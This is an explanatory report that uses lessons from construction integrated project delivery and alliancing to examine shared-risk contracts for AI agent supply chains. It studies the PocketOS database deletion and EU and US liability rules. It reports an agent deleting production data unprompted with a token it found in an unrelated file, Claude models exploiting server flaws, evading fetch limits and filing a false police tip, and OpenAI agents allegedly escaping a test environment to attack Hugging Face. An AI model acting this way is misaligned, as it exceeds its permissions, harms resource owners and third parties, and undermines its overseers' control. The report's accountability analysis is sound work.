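# Shared-risk contracts for AI supply chains: lessons from integrated project delivery and alliancing

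## AI supply chains and multiparty construction contracts

In a shared-risk contract, several firms on one project put part of their profit into a common pool, and how much each firm gets back depends on the result of the whole project. The firms usually promise not to sue each other over most mistakes. Owners of hospitals, water works and railways have used such contracts since the 1990s, mostly in North America, Australia and Finland. Like buildings, AI agents (programs in which an AI model plans and carries out tasks with little human involvement) depend on several firms. Those firms have separate two-party contracts with each other, and sometimes no contract at all.

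### Four roles behind one agent

A small travel agency might keep its customer records in HubSpot, a company that sells software for sales and customer service, and set up one of HubSpot's "Breeze" agents to update the records whenever a booking changes. OpenAI is the *model provider*, the firm that trains the agent's language model and supplies access to it. HubSpot is the *tool provider*, the firm whose software lets the model act, here by reading and changing records. The agency is the *deployer* because it uses the agent for its own purposes. The *resource owner* is whoever owns or controls the data, account or service the agent acts on. The agency and HubSpot share this role because the agency owns the records and HubSpot runs the database that holds them.

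Such overlaps are normal. OpenAI supplies both the model and the surrounding software for ChatGPT Agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), divides the chain more finely. It separates platform providers, tooling providers and app developers, and notes that one organisation may play several parts. Its chart has no separate place for the resource owner, which is a real omission. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, points out that agents which browse the web act on sites whose owners may have no relationship with the agent's developer and no way to negotiate terms. Amazon, for example, threatened legal action against the AI company Perplexity because Perplexity's browsing agent did not identify itself as an agent.

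Now suppose the travel agency's agent confuses two customers with the same surname and deletes one of them. The model misread the record. But HubSpot's software gave the model permission to delete, and the agency let the agent run without asking a person first. According to Staufer and colleagues, Breeze agents require approval by default, yet agents that start automatically can work in the background without it. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use its customers will find, and the customers cannot inspect how the model behaves. Each firm can truthfully name something another firm did that led to the loss. (The deletion of the PocketOS database in April 2026 was a loss of this type, on a larger scale.)

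### Many hands and short sight

When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. This is known as the "many hands" problem. Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computer systems raise a particular form of it, since groups build them, often with components from elsewhere. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that the problem has since changed because AI products now run on services that stay under the control of the separate companies supplying them.

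Responsibility is therefore spread across firms. Typically no single firm controls the whole chain, and firms contribute unequally to a bad outcome. Some supply a background service that made no difference to it. The firms involved can also change from one run to the next, because the output of one service may determine where the data goes afterward.

Firms also have limited knowledge of the rest of the chain. Cobbe and colleagues use the term *accountability horizon* for the point beyond which a firm cannot see. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but often nothing further. OpenAI knows HubSpot as a customer but has little reason to know that a travel agency using HubSpot turned off an approval step. The agency, in turn, does not see how OpenAI tested the model. This is bad for safety because judging a risk requires knowing both how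 the provider built the model and what the deployer uses it for, and in many cases nobody knows both. When a component goes wrong, the firms downstream may find out only from odd behaviour, and may then struggle to tell where in the chain the problem started.

That paper bases its argument on how cloud services work and doesn't count how often the horizon hides a fault. Staufer and colleagues supply some indirect evidence. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of their 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Business agents such as Breeze did worst, with two thirds of their entries missing. Only four of the 30 agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it. Firms may tell their customers more in private than they publish, but a travel agency buying on standard terms probably learns little more than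 the public does.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why deployers ("users" in the paper) do not hear of risks that their suppliers created. The supplier may know of the risk but not disclose it, most likely to protect commercial confidentiality; the supplier may not know of it either; or the risk may appear only when the components work together. A contract that makes suppliers share the cost of a loss gives them a reason to disclose the risks they know about, but they still cannot disclose those they don't. A fault that arises from the combination will be found only if someone has a reason to test the components together. Under separate contracts, that job tends to fall to the deployer, often the party with the least expertise.

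Information also has to travel upstream. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, gives the example of a hospital that uses an AI tool to look for cancer in lung X-rays. The tool transcribes doctors' spoken comments using voice recognition that its developer bought from another company. If the comments come out garbled, the hospital will notice first, but the firm that can fix the fault is two steps up the supply chain. Brown concludes that firms need a way to pass problems up the chain to whichever supplier is best placed to fix them.

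### Who sits at the centre

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (November 2026), Cen, Gailmard and colleagues quantified these dependencies. They gathered more than 13,000 public documents from the previous four years, such as news articles, press releases and company blogs, and used a language model to record who supplied, funded or worked with whom. They checked 50 of the recorded ties by hand. Forty-five were right in every detail checked, one had the wrong status, and the sources for the other four were no longer available.

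Among the 3,677 companies with established ties to one another, the best-connected tenth held 80% of the ties. Among the 1,204 companies in the part of the map that covers AI models, the figure was 85%, and the ties were as concentrated as if about 28 companies held equal shares of them. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had the most ties overall. The top tenth's share dipped in 2023 and then rose gradually, even as the number of companies grew.

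These are shares of reported ties, not money, so a small partnership that made the news counts as much as a supply deal worth billions. The search also started from 36 model providers, which pushes model providers towards the middle of the map. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting by revenue would show more concentration, which is plausible, but they did not measure it. The other survey, by Staufer and colleagues, also found dependence on models, with nearly all of its 30 agents relying on GPT, Claude or Gemini.

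This concentration means that only a handful of model providers would have to agree to a shared contract. But it also means that each provider has so many customers that no single one matters much to it, and Cobbe and colleagues describe take-it-or-leave-it terms as typical. A single client matters far more to a builder whose work includes one large hospital.

The usual advice to deployers is to write better two-party contracts. IMDA tells them to specify each party's contractual obligations on matters such as security and performance, and to reconsider the deployment if gaps remain. The construction industry has long tried this approach.

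### The same problem on a building site

On a conventional project, the owner signs one contract with an architect or engineer and another with a builder. The designer and the builder have no contract with each other. Suppose the drawings show an air duct where a steel beam has to go. The builder's price covers what the drawings show, so the builder asks the owner for more money and time. The designer replies that a competent builder would have seen the clash and worked around it. Whoever loses the argument pays, and if neither can prove its case, the owner may well pay.

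Each firm therefore has a financial interest in the other being at fault. This gives it a reason to collect evidence for a future dispute, avoid writing anything that might count as an admission, and wait to raise another firm's mistake until it can support a claim. A builder who notices the clash before bidding can even profit by bidding low and charging for the change later. Many builders and designers behave better than this, but the contracts don't reward them for it.

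Owners in the United States mostly choose among three methods, and these are the ones against which researchers compare multiparty contracts:

- In **design-bid-build**, the owner pays a designer to complete the drawings, then takes bids and signs a second contract with a builder, often the cheapest.
- In **construction management at risk**, the owner still signs separately with designer and builder, but brings the builder in during design to advise on cost and method, and the builder then commits to a maximum price.
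- In **design-build**, a single firm or joint venture takes on both the design and the construction under one contract with the owner.

Design-build already keeps the owner out of disputes like the one over the duct, because one firm is responsible for both design and construction. (The dispute may continue inside that firm, whose designer is often a subcontractor.) The closest AI equivalent is a company that supplies both the model and the tools. Staufer and colleagues note that this integration in principle lets OpenAI coordinate safety across ChatGPT Agent, from the model to the finished product, and that the developers of most chat agents cannot do the same because they rely on another company's model. The case for a shared-risk contract is strongest for those agents, since no single supplier could be responsible for the whole system.

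### What one shared contract changes

A *multiparty agreement* replaces the separate contracts with one that the owner, the lead designer and the builder all sign. Designing Buildings Wiki's *Integrated project delivery (IPD)* describes a version in which the owner reimburses the firms' costs. The firms agree their profit as a lump sum at the start, and lose some or all of it if the project runs late or over budget. After the profit is used up, the owner usually keeps reimbursing costs, so a firm can lose no more than its profit. Subcontractors can join the arrangement or stay on ordinary contracts. The formula differs from project to project, and the American hospital group Sutter Health wrote one of the early ones.

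In the duct and beam example, the cost of the fix now comes out of everyone's profit, no matter who made the drawing error. Correcting a drawing costs far less than cutting steel, so the builder who spots the clash gains by speaking up at once, and the designer has less to fear from admitting the mistake. But the firm that made the mistake pays only part of the bill, which could make it less careful than if it paid for everything, and the owner bears any cost that the lost profit does not cover.

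People in the industry use several names for these arrangements, not always consistently. *Integrated project delivery* (IPD), used mainly in North America, combines a multiparty agreement, shared risk and reward, and early involvement of the builders. An *alliance*, common in Australia and Finland, also requires the parties to decide unanimously and to give up most of their claims against each other, with listed exceptions such as deliberate default. Many IPD contracts also include a waiver of claims, so the two categories overlap. *Partnering* is looser. Usually the firms keep their ordinary contracts and add a charter of good intentions, joint workshops and a procedure for settling disputes early. They can still sue, and no firm's profit depends on another's work, so a successful partnering project is not evidence for pooling profit.

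### The question

Does pooling gains and losses make firms prevent, find and report faults better than separate contracts do?

A firm may work carefully but inspect badly, or inspect well but keep the results to itself. This makes the obvious statistics hard to interpret. A project with many non-conformance reports, the formal records that work does not meet its specification, may have a careless builder or an unusually honest one, and a low count is just as ambiguous.

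Risk pooling also usually comes with other practices. IPD involves builders during design, which could catch a clash between a duct and a beam under any payment scheme, and construction management at risk does much the same without a shared pool. Owners who choose a multiparty agreement may also be more experienced than other owners, or pick better firms. Researchers who find fewer defects under IPD have to account for these differences before attributing the result to the pool.

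The date on which the firms divide the pool also matters. A latent defect, one that comes to light only after handover, may cost the pool nothing if the money has already been paid out. A firm that suspects such a defect near the end of a job therefore has a reason to keep quiet, and its partners all share that reason. In construction, handover provides a natural settlement date. An AI agent has no equivalent, because the model provider keeps updating the model while the agent is at work, and the travel agency may change what it uses the agent for at any time. Anyone drafting a shared-risk contract for an agent would have to choose a date.

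## The PocketOS database deletion of April 2026

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use to manage bookings, payments, customer records and vehicles. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the company's live database in about nine seconds. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic was the model provider. The tool provider was Anysphere, usually called Cursor after the coding program it makes. PocketOS was the deployer, and it shared the role of resource owner with Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, because PocketOS owned the records and Railway set the rules for deleting them. Railway in turn depends on Google Cloud, which knocked it offline on 20 May 2026 by blocking its account, according to an update to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024).

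### How the agent deleted the data

Most of the story comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who posted it on the social network X the following day. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the software where developers try out changes. By his account, this happened next:

1. The agent met a credential mismatch, meaning that the login details it was using did not match what the system expected.
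2. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage on Railway's servers. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. For that it needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password between programs. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single request containing the token, the delete command and the volume's ID. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume at once, with no confirmation step.
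5. The volume held the production data, the live records that customers relied on. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same place, so those disappeared too.

Railway confirms the central part of Crane's account. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found a token on the customer's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Crane is the only source for the routine task, the purpose of the token and the agent's instructions.

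It is less clear why the agent made the deletion. Crane asked it for an explanation and published the answer. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging system and had not checked whether the live system shared the volume. It also quoted a rule against destructive commands and admitted breaking it. Several headlines called this a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and from the current conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. An angry question will therefore tend to produce an apology. The agent's answer is fair evidence of its instructions, which Crane says match Cursor's documented rules and his own, but poor evidence of why it didn't follow them.

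Reports also differ on the date of the deletion. Live Science and the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page both give Friday 24 April, which matches Crane's account. Crane posted on the Saturday, wrote that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon", and elsewhere in the post called 23 April the day before the deletion. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, an ABC News report (Leib, 2026), implies Saturday 25 April.

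### What PocketOS lost

On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could reach was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Early reports treated the data loss as permanent. Farrant (2026), in *AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology*, described an outage of more than 30 hours, and Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) called the destruction "irretrievable". The data was back by then or soon after. Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, according to Leib, and Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has all its data again. A follow-up report, Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that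 deleted company's entire database* (2026), says the data was recovered "apparently in full". The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-written entry in its AI incident monitor, still lists significant data loss, which is out of date, although the outage did disrupt the rental firms' weekend.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Crane, however, says he alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and that Cooper replied that it "shouldn't be possible". Thirty hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Crane has since praised Cooper for acting the moment he found out, which is hard to reconcile with that first exchange. Either way, Railway did not restore the data until about two days after the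 deletion.

Abdelwahab's post offers a partial explanation. The delete command made the backups look unavailable on Railway's screens. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer sets up its own. Railway therefore had the means to recover the data all weekend, while another firm was piecing together bookings from emails. This is the accountability horizon that Cobbe and colleagues described, and here it probably did more harm to the rental firms than the deletion itself.

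### Six safeguards and who held them

Any of the first four safeguards below, or the last, could have prevented the deletion or made it reversible. A separate backup would have shortened the recovery. The costs are rough estimates for a small company and its suppliers, except for delayed deletion, which Railway added in less than a week.

| Safeguard | Who controlled it | State on 24 April | Rough cost |
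|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour: the model stops and asks before deleting | Anthropic | The model went ahead | High, with no guarantee of success |
| Agent permissions: a person approves destructive commands | Cursor built the controls; PocketOS chose the settings | The command ran without approval | Seconds per approval, and a slower agent |
| Token scope: a token for web domains can only change web domains | Railway designed the tokens; PocketOS chose one | The token gave access to the whole account | Minutes to choose a narrower token; perhaps weeks for Railway to add limits by task |
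| Delayed deletion: data stays recoverable for a time | Railway | 48 hours for deletions on the website, none for requests from programs | A few days' work, plus two days of storage |
| Separate backups: a recent copy sits elsewhere | PocketOS; Railway also held copies | PocketOS could reach only a three-month-old copy | A few hours, then perhaps tens of dollars a month |
| Storage of secrets: the agent cannot read powerful tokens | PocketOS | The token sat in a file within the agent's reach | An hour or two |

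Better model behaviour is the only expensive item and also the least dependable. PocketOS was using what Crane calls Anthropic's flagship model, with written safety rules, and it deleted the data anyway. The problem also occurs when one company supplies both the model and the tool. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that in September 2026 an agent running on Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Crane concludes that written instructions only advise a model and that suppliers have to build the enforcement into the systems around it, and the PocketOS incident supports this conclusion.

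Approval steps are harder to get right than they look. Crane wants deletion to require confirmation, such as typing the volume's name, but a commenter on the programming site The Daily WTF objected that an agent would just type it. Crane also suggests approval by text message or email, which avoids this problem if the agent can't read the messages. Another commenter noted that Amazon's cloud service lets customers lock important resources, so that deleting one takes two requests. This works only if the agent's token can't remove the lock. Crane doesn't say whether PocketOS had turned off any of Cursor's approval prompts, which matters a good deal for deciding how much Cursor was at fault.

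Crane and Railway give different accounts of the tokens. Crane says that every token had full power, while Abdelwahab lists narrower types that Railway already offered, including one limited to a single project and, if the customer wishes, a single environment such as staging. Both may be right, because project tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, restrict where a token works but not what it can do there. A token for managing the live system's web domains might therefore still have been able to delete that system's data. To prevent that, Railway would have had to build limits by task, which its customers were requesting.

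Delayed deletion of a volume also does not protect against commands that erase the data inside it. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a later Railway customer, docrocket-mad, asked for help after losing data this way. Railway replied that the safeguards in the PocketOS case did not cover this. A separate backup would have, and it takes little effort to set up. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread sungkhum started after the PocketOS deletion, one customer had already added a separate backup from a ready-made template.

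### What each firm said and changed

Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, and an old part of Railway's system that lacked the usual delay before deletion. Railway now holds every deleted volume for 48 hours, however the request arrives, and delays the deletion of backups too. It promised to make clearer what each token can do when customers create one. Abdelwahab also recommends that agents connect through Railway's own connector for AI tools, which offers a fixed set of actions and uses short-lived tokens, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue." That claim is too strong, because the connector only limits what an agent can do through it, and the agent at PocketOS went looking for a token in a file and used a different route.

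Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion. ABC News had asked both companies for comment and Live Science had asked Anthropic, but neither outlet reported a reply. None of this coverage reports a change by either company in response to the incident. Crane pointed out that Cursor's documentation advertises guardrails against commands that could destroy production systems. He also cited a Cursor employee's December 2025 admission of a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep an agent from changing anything until a person approves.

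PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reports that Crane told critics "We owned our mistake", which he identified as keeping a production key on a company computer. He compared his suppliers to a carmaker selling airbags that don't exist. He told ABC News that he would keep using AI every day, but did not describe any change in how PocketOS stores its keys or supervises its agents.

Many people thought that PocketOS alone was to blame. One Daily WTF commenter wrote that the failure "belongs entirely to PocketOS", and others said much the same. They have a case, because PocketOS left a powerful token where an agent could read it and kept no recent copy of its data outside Railway. Railway's documentation also stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* is milder, attributing the loss "in part" to the decision to give an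 agent access to production code.

The milder view fits the facts better. Either PocketOS or Railway could have prevented the loss by itself, and Railway concedes that its process for creating tokens "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Crane says he would never have stored the token had he known what it could do. A delay on deletion also protects every Railway customer, including those who have never read the documentation, while PocketOS protects only itself by hiding its tokens.

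### What the contracts said

Crane wrote that he had contacted a lawyer, but standard supplier terms would probably have given him little basis for a claim. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents from nine providers of AI coding tools, including Cursor, Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub. The study drew candidates from an earlier survey of 90 coding assistants and from industry summaries, and kept tools whose terms were public. Two researchers independently sorted the clauses by subject, such as ownership or liability, and discussed doubtful cases until they agreed. They last accessed the documents ten weeks before the deletion. Cursor's terms were dated 13 January 2026 and probably still applied.

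All nine providers leave the user responsible for checking what the tool produces and for the consequences of using it. Warranties, the promises that a product will work properly, are limited. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, Claude is supplied "as is" and its use is "solely at your own risk". These conditions cover text and "Actions", which include manipulating software, so they also apply to agents.

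An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from legal claims, and under these terms it is mostly the customer who indemnifies the supplier. Replit, which sells a rival coding tool, requires users to cover any loss it suffers because of their use of the platform. Cursor's indemnity is narrower and covers claims arising from unauthorised use, breaches of law or of other people's rights, and content the user submits. If a rental firm had sued Cursor over its lost bookings, Cursor might have tried to make PocketOS cover the claim, although a deletion that nobody requested does not clearly fit any of those categories. OpenAI does indemnify business customers against some claims over its models' output, but not if the customers disabled or ignored the relevant safety features.

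Liability caps limit what a supplier pays even when it is at fault. Anthropic's consumer terms cap liability at $100 or the amount the customer has paid, whichever is greater. PocketOS used Claude through Cursor, so this cap probably did not apply to it, but it gives a sense of scale. Railway's standard terms also limit its warranties and cap damages. Its *Enterprise Agreement*, for its largest customers, adds commitments on support and uptime, and mutual indemnities for damage to third parties. Crane does not say which plan PocketOS had.

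Treude's findings are preliminary. The study quotes examples without counting how many providers use each kind of clause, and it looks at published terms, which large buyers can often negotiate. Caps are also defensible, since a supplier charging a modest subscription cannot insure every customer's whole business. Treude's main objection is that the terms treat whatever an agent does as the user's own use of the product. That made sense when a programmer read each suggestion before accepting it. Treude proposes assigning responsibility separately for starting, approving and carrying out an action. On Crane's account, no person started or approved the deletion at PocketOS, but under the standard terms this makes no difference. Statutes may override some of these clauses, but they do not require any supplier to check how its product works with the others.

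### A gap that Railway already knew about

Eleven days before the deletion, a customer asked for help on Railway's support forum in the thread *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). The customer had meant to remove a duplicate volume but had deleted the production data, using the same command that the agent later used. A Railway employee replied that the command deleted data immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions through the website. The reply did not mention disaster backups. The thread later closed automatically, marked "solved".

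Railway therefore knew that its two routes worked differently and that a customer, who reported making the mistake personally, had lost data because of the difference. It closed the gap only after the PocketOS deletion, as Crane's post spread toward more than 6.8 million views. Cooper says that improvements were already in development, which may be true. But the first customer bore its own loss, so Railway had little financial reason to hurry. A contract that made Railway share such losses would have given it one. It is unclear from this case whether that would have been enough, and bad publicity led Railway to make the fix within days without such a contract.

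A developer could have found the fault in an afternoon by trying the web-domain token on a dummy volume, which would have shown that the token could delete data and that the deletion was immediate. No contract paid any of the three companies to test the whole setup. Cursor had no reason to test Railway's tokens, Railway could not see which files PocketOS's agent could read, and PocketOS assumed that both products were safe.

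## What the law assigns to each party in an AI supply chain

A contract binds only the firms that sign it. Suppose Anthropic, Cursor, Railway and PocketOS had agreed in advance to split the cost of a lost database four ways. A court would normally hold them to the split. But the people waiting at the rental counters had no part in the agreement, and would have kept whatever rights the law gave them against each of the four. Regulators would have kept their powers too. The firms could decide who finally bears a fine or an award of damages, but not whether a regulator or court may impose one. (Courts in some countries won't even enforce a promise to reimburse a fine.)

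Within that limit, firms have wide freedom, and some AI contracts already share risk. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) is a law firm's guide to hiring a consultancy that builds AI agents into a client's systems. It describes a "shared" deal in which the two sides might agree a target budget, split any savings, and cut the consultancy's rates once costs pass the target. The consultancy can also earn a bonus for results. In the guide's example, each second saved in a process is worth $100 a month to the client, and the consultancy gets $50 of that. This deal resembles the target-cost arrangement in a construction alliance, but only the client and the consultancy sign it, the model provider keeps its own separate terms, and the bonus rewards speed and savings, not finding faults.

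### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, imposes duties that public authorities enforce, mostly through fines. It does not give an injured person a claim for damages. In the travel agency example, OpenAI is the provider of a "general-purpose AI model" under the Act, HubSpot is the provider of the AI system, and the agency is the deployer. Most of the duties on HubSpot and the agency apply only to "high-risk" systems. These are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring.

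| Party | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and tell downstream firms what it can and can't do; for the most capable models, also assess serious risks and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025; the European Commission can enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, build in logging and human oversight, and show before sale that the system complies | 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
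| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs and report serious incidents | Same dates as for the system's provider |

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the high-risk duties for sensitive uses were due to start in August 2026 until lawmakers postponed them that summer. It adds that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that edits travel bookings is not high-risk, and neither was the coding agent at PocketOS, so the high-risk duties would not have applied to the April deletion even in Europe with every rule in force. The Act also has no role for the owner of a website that an agent visits uninvited.

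Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the legal provider, and takes on the provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a "substantial modification" to one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it when assessing the system and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose.

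If the travel agency told its booking agent to rank job applicants as well, the agency would become the provider of a hiring system, with duties written for a software manufacturer. HubSpot would have to hand over information and help the agency comply, unless it had clearly stated that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system. One sentence in HubSpot's terms could therefore leave the agency to comply without that help. When a firm puts its name on someone else's high-risk system, the Act also allows the two firms to allocate the duties differently by contract.

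Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each firm that supplies tools, services or components for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. This agreement is the closest the Act comes to a compulsory supply-chain contract, but it does not deal with money or require the suppliers to test their products together.

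Gardhouse and colleagues argue that duties based on disclosure by providers do not adequately address the many hands problem. The PocketOS case supports their argument, because nothing Anthropic could have disclosed about Claude would have revealed that a Railway token for web domains could delete a database.

### Compensation under EU product law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation if they prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, without having to prove that anyone was careless. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, through national laws that member states must pass by that date. Older products stay under a 1985 directive. A sufficiently large software update can count as a new product, so an agent launched in 2025 could still come under the new rules.

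Software is a product under the new directive, even if customers only use it over the internet. Free and open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt. If a manufacturer builds a defective component into its product and the component makes the product defective, the component's maker is liable alongside the manufacturer. OpenAI could therefore be liable for a defective model inside HubSpot's agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they decide whether it is defective.

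When several firms are liable for the same damage, their liability can be *joint and several*, meaning that the injured person can claim the whole loss from any one of them, and that firm must then recover the others' shares. Suppose a faulty AI agent injures someone, the damages are €90,000, and three firms are equally responsible. The victim can collect all €90,000 from the richest firm. If one of the other two is bankrupt, the solvent firms, rather than the victim, bear its share.

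No contract can limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person. However, the directive allows a manufacturer that builds in software from a small company to promise not to seek reimbursement from that company if the software turns out to be defective. This promise is similar to the waivers of claims in a construction alliance, and it does not affect the injured person's rights. National law governs such promises between larger firms.

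The directive does not compensate businesses for the loss of professional data. A company cannot claim at all, because only natural persons (human beings) have the right to compensation. A self-employed consultant is a natural person, but the directive does not cover destroyed data that the owner uses for professional purposes. For physical property, it excludes only things used exclusively for work. If a defective agent ruined a laptop that the consultant used for both client files and family photos, the directive would cover the laptop and the photos but not the client files.

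A claim by PocketOS would fail on both grounds. The drivers stranded at the rental counters were natural persons, but they lost time and money, which the directive doesn't cover without injury or damage to property or private data. The most likely victims of a business agent are other businesses, so the EU's strictest liability rule doesn't cover much of the harm that a shared-risk contract for agents would have to address.

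A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, might have helped them. It would have covered fault-based claims by companies as well as individuals. Courts could have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a firm's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. A European business that loses its records must therefore rely on its contracts or on each country's ordinary rules on fault.

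### Claims for money in the United States

American law generally lets businesses limit their liability to each other, and both negotiated contracts and suppliers' standard terms do so. According to Mayer Brown, integration agreements often exclude liability for indirect losses and cap the rest based on fees, with higher "super caps" for certain categories. If the cap equaled its fees, a consultancy paid $200,000 to set up an AI agent would owe at most $200,000, even if the agent caused a $5 million loss. Mayer Brown observes that neither side can model the risk well, so the argument over liability may determine the structure of the whole deal.

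California's Supreme Court held in 2025 that a contract cannot cap damages for wilful injury. But a supplier does not wilfully injure anyone merely because its agent misjudges a command.

A business with no contract faces a different obstacle, the *economic loss rule*. Someone who loses money through another's carelessness, but suffers no injury or damage to their own property, usually cannot sue for negligence. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, businesses that had lost customers when residents moved away sued the gas company. California's Supreme Court rejected their negligence claims in 2019 because the businesses had suffered only financial loss. Courts worry that without the rule there would be no clear limit on such claims, since one accident can reduce sales at thousands of firms.

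The rule has exceptions, for example where the defendant had a special relationship with the victim. American courts also disagree on whether deleted data counts as damaged property, so a firm whose records an agent erased might have a claim. A firm that lost a weekend's bookings because its supplier's database was down could probably claim only against the supplier, under their contract.

### Website owners who had signed nothing

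As Staufer and colleagues warned, agents also act on sites whose owners have no relationship with the developer. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes such cases. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and bypassed requirements for a token or a fee to reach data. They also used link-shortening services to evade limits on their own web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies.

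On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police web form. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that this happened during a test in which the model had to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model came across a page about the murder and wrote that it had seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting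 the false tip "unacceptable".

Anthropic supplied the model, wrote the instructions and ran the test, so there was no many hands problem. But the police department, the resource owner, had no contract to enforce. It probably lost a little staff time, and the economic loss rule would bar compensation for that. A federal law against computer misuse allows some victims to sue, but it generally requires at least $5,000 in losses and intentional access without permission. Courts have not settled what counts as intent when no person chose the action.

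Anthropic says that the cases had minimal real-world impact, that it notified each agency, and that it withheld the organisations' names at their request and to protect their systems. Withholding the names is reasonable, but it makes Anthropic's assessment of the impact hard for outsiders to check. Four advocacy groups have since named more of the affected sites in a lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI agents bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts, tried to hack a University of New Mexico digital library and gained access to an Australian government healthcare database. The groups ask for a court order, not compensation for the website owners. California's Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to show first that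 they themselves lost money or property.

A shared-risk contract could promise to compensate outsiders like these and require the firms to notify them quickly, but it could not oblige the outsiders to accept the payment as a settlement.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* in San Francisco Superior Court over a July attack on Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told the company days later.

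Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance, an interference with rights the whole community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the filing counts about 700 agents and states that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 losses of control but disclosed only 27 publicly. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI has said that the incident did not affect customer data, probably meaning its own customers' data.

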